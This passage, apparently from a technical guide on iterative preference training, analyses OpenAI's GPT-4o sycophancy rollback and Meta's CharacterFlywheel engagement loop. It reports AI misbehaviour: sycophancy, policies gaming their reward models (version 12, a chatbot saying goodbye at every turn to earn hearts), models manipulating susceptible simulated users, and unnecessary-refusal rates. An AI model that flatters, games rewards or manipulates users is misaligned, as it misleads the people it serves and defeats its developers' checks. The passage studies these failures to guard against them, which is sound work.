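OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The training method was also reinforcement learning with several rewards, which differs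 considerably from DPO.

The failure of the checks is better documented. Automatic evaluations and a trial with a small group of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had reacted well. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared much of the new reward's bias towards models that please people too much.

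OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that behavioural problems can block a launch even when user trials look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a reply quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling any use of thumbs-up data risky.

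### Is preference training to blame for sycophancy?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open model families. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Each family went through only one preference stage, and GPT-4o supplied most of Tülu 3's labels, so the results don't show what repeated rounds of human feedback would do.

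When sycophancy first appears in training also depends on how it is defined. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that every base model they tested already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, especially one attributed to a professor. The base models rarely abandoned a correct answer because the user objected, and that behaviour appeared during post-training.

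Human preference data weakly favours agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, scored how agreeable the responses were in three datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Excluding ties, annotators in that dataset chose the more agreeable response 52.5% of the time, the same rate as in the flattery example.

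Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which is good behaviour, so a loop wouldn't necessarily reproduce the example. The datasets differed most on mistaken claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred disagreement.

An automatic judge's instructions can introduce a bias towards agreement. The Meta researchers asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". The researchers selected 20 values likely to encourage inappropriate agreement. For each value, they used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on the rubric and compared it with a model trained on the opposite rubric. The average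 gap in inappropriate agreement was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. Randomly selected values had effects in both directions, so teams should test a rubric before using it to label a batch.

### Checks for each round

In several of these cases, the measure developers were optimising improved while the policy got worse. Each round therefore needs some evidence that was not used in training.

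An independent annotator, meaning a judge or reward model that never labels training pairs, should also compare the new policy with the previous one. If the training annotator gives the new policy a 60% win rate and the independent one gives it 50%, the policy has probably learned the training annotator's quirks. The independent annotator should belong to a different model family and be trained on different data.

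People should compare the new policy with both the previous version and the first one, without knowing which is which. The comparison with the first version helps reveal gradual drift, which is hard to see from one round to the next. For example, if responses grow by 15% each round, no single increase looks alarming, but responses double in length after five rounds. With 500 comparisons against each earlier version, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a change in win rate between two rounds has a margin of about 6.

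Useful measures of length and variety include average response length, average sentence length, the similarity between two responses to the same prompt, and the share of prompts that yield no usable pair. The branching factor is also easy to compute, but it rose while the lucky trait was growing, so a healthy value doesn't rule out a problem.

A team should run the same safety, sycophancy and skill tests every round and never train on their prompts. It should run the sycophancy test both with and without a user profile, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

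Fixed tests can miss behaviour aimed at a small group, so people also need to read the policy's responses to recent training prompts. If a policy reliably mistreats 2% of users, a random sample of 150 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The reader may still fail to recognise subtle mistreatment, such as steering a user away from a booking.

It's best to agree on the response to a bad result before the round begins, when nobody is yet attached to the new version. The limits below are reasonable starting points that a team would need to adjust:

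| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The training annotator reports a clear gain and the independent one reports none | Stop and audit the labels |
| The win rate against the first version falls by more than 6 points | Return to the previous version |
| Average length is over 20% above the first version's, with no planned reason | Rebalance the pairs or add a length term, then repeat the round |
| Responses become much more alike, or far fewer prompts yield usable pairs | Change the prompts or sampling before buying more labels |
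| A safety or sycophancy test worsens by more than its margin of error | Block the release |
| Testers report a problem that the numbers don't show | Delay the release until someone has investigated |
| Two rounds in a row bring no measurable gain | End the loop |

To roll back, the team has to reload the old weights, restore the earlier reference model, set aside the suspect labels, and discard any reward model trained on them. It also has to check any responses the faulty policy has already generated for the next batch. These can still be useful as rejected responses, but if nearly all of them share the flaw, the team will need an earlier policy or a person to write the alternatives.

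## A documented production loop at Meta

Most of the loops described so far ran for two to four rounds in a research setting, with a model as the annotator. Meta's CharacterFlywheel report, published in March 2026, describes a much longer loop that produced 15 versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and April 2025. The model plays characters that people create in AI Studio, which Meta (2024) opened to users in the United States in July 2024. A character might be a cooking teacher or a dog that offers encouragement.

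The first seven versions came before the launch, and the team released the other eight to users at a rate of roughly one a month. The team wanted each version to be more engaging than the last, meaning people would come back more often and write more.

### One pass through the loop

1. Sample conversations from internal testers and from users, and screen them for unsafe content and identifying details.
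2. Have annotators compare responses, either in fixed conversations or at each turn of a live chat. They also mark responses that break the character's instructions, and edit some of them.
3. Train new reward models on all the comparisons so far. Pointwise models score one response at a time, and pairwise models compare two.
4. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B on high-scoring responses to recent user prompts, along with safety data, examples of tool use and Llama 3.1's own fine-tuning data.
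5. Run DPO on a small set of preference pairs.
6. Run online training, in which the policy writes new responses and a reward model scores them.
7. Test the result with benchmarks, human comparisons, reward-model win rates and counts of features such as lists and emojis.
8. Run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new or the current model. Each usually gets 10% of traffic for seven days.

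For the fourth step, the team generated several responses to each prompt and kept the best one only if its score passed a threshold. They rebuilt this set of responses for every version. Some of the responses came from 405-billion-parameter models that were too expensive to deploy, so the smaller production model could learn from a larger one.

Raw traffic is unbalanced as training data because people send many near-identical messages and favor a few popular characters. The team removed near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They required at least 10% of the sample to be first turns of conversations and limited each character to 3% of the conversations. They also filtered preference pairs by how much the two responses differed in length and emojis.

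### Reward models that go out of date in weeks

The team tested successive pointwise reward models on batches of comparisons from late 2024, including batches collected after a model's training data ended. Each cell gives accuracy on fixed conversations, then on live chats:

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
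| 18 October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| 18 November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

On later batches, the reward models' accuracy was 56% to 62% for fixed conversations and 50% to 55% for live chats, little better than guessing. Training on a new batch raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points and barely reduced accuracy on older ones. This is good evidence for training reward models on all the batches collected so far, as Meta also did for Llama 3.

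It is less clear that the preferences were drifting. If they had drifted steadily, the September model should have done worse on December's batch than on October's, but it did about equally badly on both. Each batch may instead have had its own mix of characters, response-writing models or annotators. Overlap between the training and test conversations within a batch would also produce the same pattern.

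Whatever the cause, a team that used September's reward model to label October's live chats would have produced nearly random labels. The pairs in an iterative DPO loop might be somewhat easier to label, because the best and worst of many samples usually differ more than two ordinary responses do.

Another experiment tested whether the team needed several annotators per pair. Three people independently judged each of a set of pairs from user traffic, and the team trained reward models on different selections of their labels. The table gives pointwise accuracy, then pairwise:

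| Labels used for training | Tested on one random label per pair | Tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.0% / 59.1% | 66.8% / 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% / 60.6% | 70.9% / 72.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9% / 61.5% | 70.6% / 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% / 60.7% | 71.0% / 72.5% |

Single labels were good enough for training but poor for testing, because noise in the test labels makes real improvements look smaller. If one annotator matches the true preference 70% of the time, a reward model whose accuracy improves by 4 points appears to improve by only 4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.6 points. Unanimous pairs are probably also easier, so accuracy on them overstates how well a reward model handles ordinary traffic.

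For a team with a fixed budget, this suggests paying for one label on most pairs and three on a small test set. The Meta team warns that the result concerns engagement, which is subjective, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

### A small job for DPO

DPO had a minor role in this loop. The team knew its stored pairs were off-policy and used DPO to patch urgent safety and style problems. The pairs covered safety, image generation and the general preferences from Llama 3.1. The model became engaging mainly through online training.

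One such problem was that the model answered Hindi speakers in English. The team built fine-tuning and DPO sets from conversations where this had happened, and collected extra preference pairs because the reward model also favoured English. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. The team introduced these fixes together, so DPO's share of the improvement is unknown.

DPO may also have contributed to a fault in which the model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. DPO makes the end-of-turn marker less probable along with the rest of a rejected response, which could leave a policy that rarely stops. The team left the marker out of the DPO loss, penalized long responses and searched for the prompts that set off the problem. With these measures, such loops became 57.8% less common in user traffic.

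The team first used online DPO for the main stage, then switched to GRPO. In an A/B test of models trained from the same checkpoint and data, GRPO raised engagement breadth, the average share of days on which people used the product, by 1.52% relative to online DPO. The team attributes the gain to GRPO's use of every sampled response. However, the difference is small and reported without a margin of error. Margins in the team's other post-launch tests of breadth ranged from about 0.4 to 2.4 points.

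Fresh prompts had a larger effect. The team trained the same checkpoint separately on prompts from the latest model's traffic and from earlier versions' traffic. The newer prompts raised engagement depth, the average activity among people who used the product, by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

Unlike in most comparisons in earlier sections, the policy wrote new responses in both runs, and only the preceding conversations differed. In a long chat, the prompt includes the model's own earlier turns, so a policy trained on old traffic learns to continue conversations that a different model began. A DPO team that regenerates every response but keeps its old multi-turn prompts could have the same problem. The newer traffic may also have had different users and topics, and the test can't separate their effects from that of the model change.

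The team first selected prompts by difficulty, favouring those on which the policy's responses had low average scores. But the reward model gave long conversations low scores regardless of quality, so role-play and romantic chats ended up with four times their proper share. The team switched to prompts on which the scores of different responses varied most, a sign that the policy could do well but not reliably.

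Unwanted style could also carry over from the conversation history. In one experiment, the team deleted all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not earn reward directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the policy's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns, and began cleaning the prompts as well. Copying alone doesn't quite explain why the number kept growing. Responses with emojis may also have had warmer wording, which the reward model could still reward.

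### Version 12

The table shows the A/B results for the eight versions after launch, with approximate 95% margins of error. The last two columns show how often the pointwise reward models scored the new version's responses higher than the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
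| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.4 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, but it lost to its predecessor on internal traffic, and engagement depth fell when real users tried it. The team concluded that online training had overfitted to the user-traffic reward model. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60%, with a limit of 65%.

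A cap on the win rate makes sense because reward models make mistakes. Suppose a reward model picks the better response 71% of the time, about the pointwise accuracy on unanimous pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to which version wrote the response. Even a version that was better on every prompt would then get a win rate of only 71%. Version 12's 70.7% would mean that it was better on almost every prompt, which is hard to believe. More likely, the policy had learned to produce responses the reward model overrates. This calculation is rough, since reward models are more accurate when the two responses differ a lot.

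The 65% limit doesn't fit the team's own results very well. Versions 11, 12 and 14 all exceeded it on user traffic, but only version 12 failed, and the other two were among the most successful. The report describes versions 13 to 15 as staying within the limit, although version 14 reached 68.1%. The team may have been using a separate pairwise reward model, which gave version 14 a win rate of 64.0% and version 12 one of 66.8%. The gap between the two kinds of traffic distinguishes version 12 much more clearly, at 27 points compared with 11 for version 14. One failure isn't enough to show where either limit should be. I would trust the gap more than the cap, but a team copying this loop should set its own limits from its own A/B tests.

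### Thumbs-up and hearts

It would be simpler to train on users' reactions directly. The team built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and their scores generally agreed with the preference reward model's. They decided against using them as rewards in online training, for several reasons:

- Users often ignore a helpful clarifying question and reward the final answer, so the model learns that clarifying questions are bad.
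- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a chat, next to thanks and good wishes, which teaches flattery.
- Some kinds of conversation get more positive reactions than others, so a model can predict reactions from the topic and ignore the quality of the response.
- A user who was already happy may approve of a poor response.

The predictions still helped to rank responses for fine-tuning, where the policy has less opportunity to exploit them.

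Another Meta team did train on reactions, and its results support this caution. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict which messages from the Meta AI assistant would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained on this reward model, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The researchers then added this score to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, with either a small or a larger weight.

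In an A/B test, the larger weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, which was only about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. In some chats the assistant said goodbye at every turn. This overoptimisation occurred despite the correlation of 0.95. With the smaller weight, hearts rose by 9.7%, helpfulness fell by 4% and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes.

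### What seven successes out of eight are worth

Meta reports that seven of the eight deployed versions raised engagement. This is true of both measures, though the exception was version 8 for breadth and version 12 for depth. Allowing for the margins of error, four versions clearly improved both measures and another two clearly improved one. These are good results for a live product, and they are stronger evidence than a judge model's win rate because users were assigned at random and didn't know they were grading anything.

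Some of the gains came from image generation rather than the preference loop. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which raised breadth by about 1.7%, equal to the version's entire gain. In version 10, the model began adding images without being asked, which the team considers the main reason for that version's improvement.

Depth is also easy to misread because it leaves out people who didn't use the product, so Meta was right to report breadth alongside it. Suppose 50 people send ten messages each and 50 send two, for an average of six. If half of the light users leave, the average rises to 7.3, even though the product has lost users and messages.

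The tests lasted a week, and gains that come from novelty can fade. Multiplying the eight breadth results together gives a total rise of about 21%, but only if every gain lasted. The team's chart of cumulative engagement also rises, though they acknowledge that the model updates don't explain all of the increase. Keeping a small group of users on an early version would have measured the cumulative effect more directly.

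In one experiment, this kind of appeal did fade. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the same base model Meta used, every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

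Over the same month, people became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, which also left them more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to participants' emotional or social health. Someone may therefore keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less and less, and Meta's measures would count every visit as a success.

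A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, another companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more engaged with chatbots reported slightly lower wellbeing, which the paper links mostly to spending less time with other people. The study is observational, so people who were already becoming isolated may have used the chatbots more. These findings don't show that Meta's characters harmed anyone, but they do mean rising engagement isn't enough to show that the characters helped. Training models to increase engagement also creates the kind of incentive that led language models to manipulate susceptible simulated users in experiments by Williams and colleagues.

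Some of the improvements look like plain benefits. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But version 7 did worse than Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size at math (50.5% against 68.0% on the MATH benchmark) and coding (66.6% against 86.0% on MBPP). By version 14, the MATH score had partly recovered to 58.7%, but the MBPP score had fallen further, to 55.8%. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a chat character but would be a poor one for a general assistant.

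The evidence also comes from one company describing its own product. The text puts unnecessary refusals on user traffic below 5% by the end, but the appendix lists 20.4% for version 15. Outsiders can't check either figure or repeat the A/B tests. Meta has since changed the product. It paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*), and in August it stopped people from creating new characters or editing old ones.

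Teams building a similar loop may struggle to copy its most useful part, the test on a large number of real users, because few teams have that many. The reward model trained on user traffic gave version 12 its best score yet. Internal comparisons suggested a problem, but the user test was needed to confirm that version 12 was worse.
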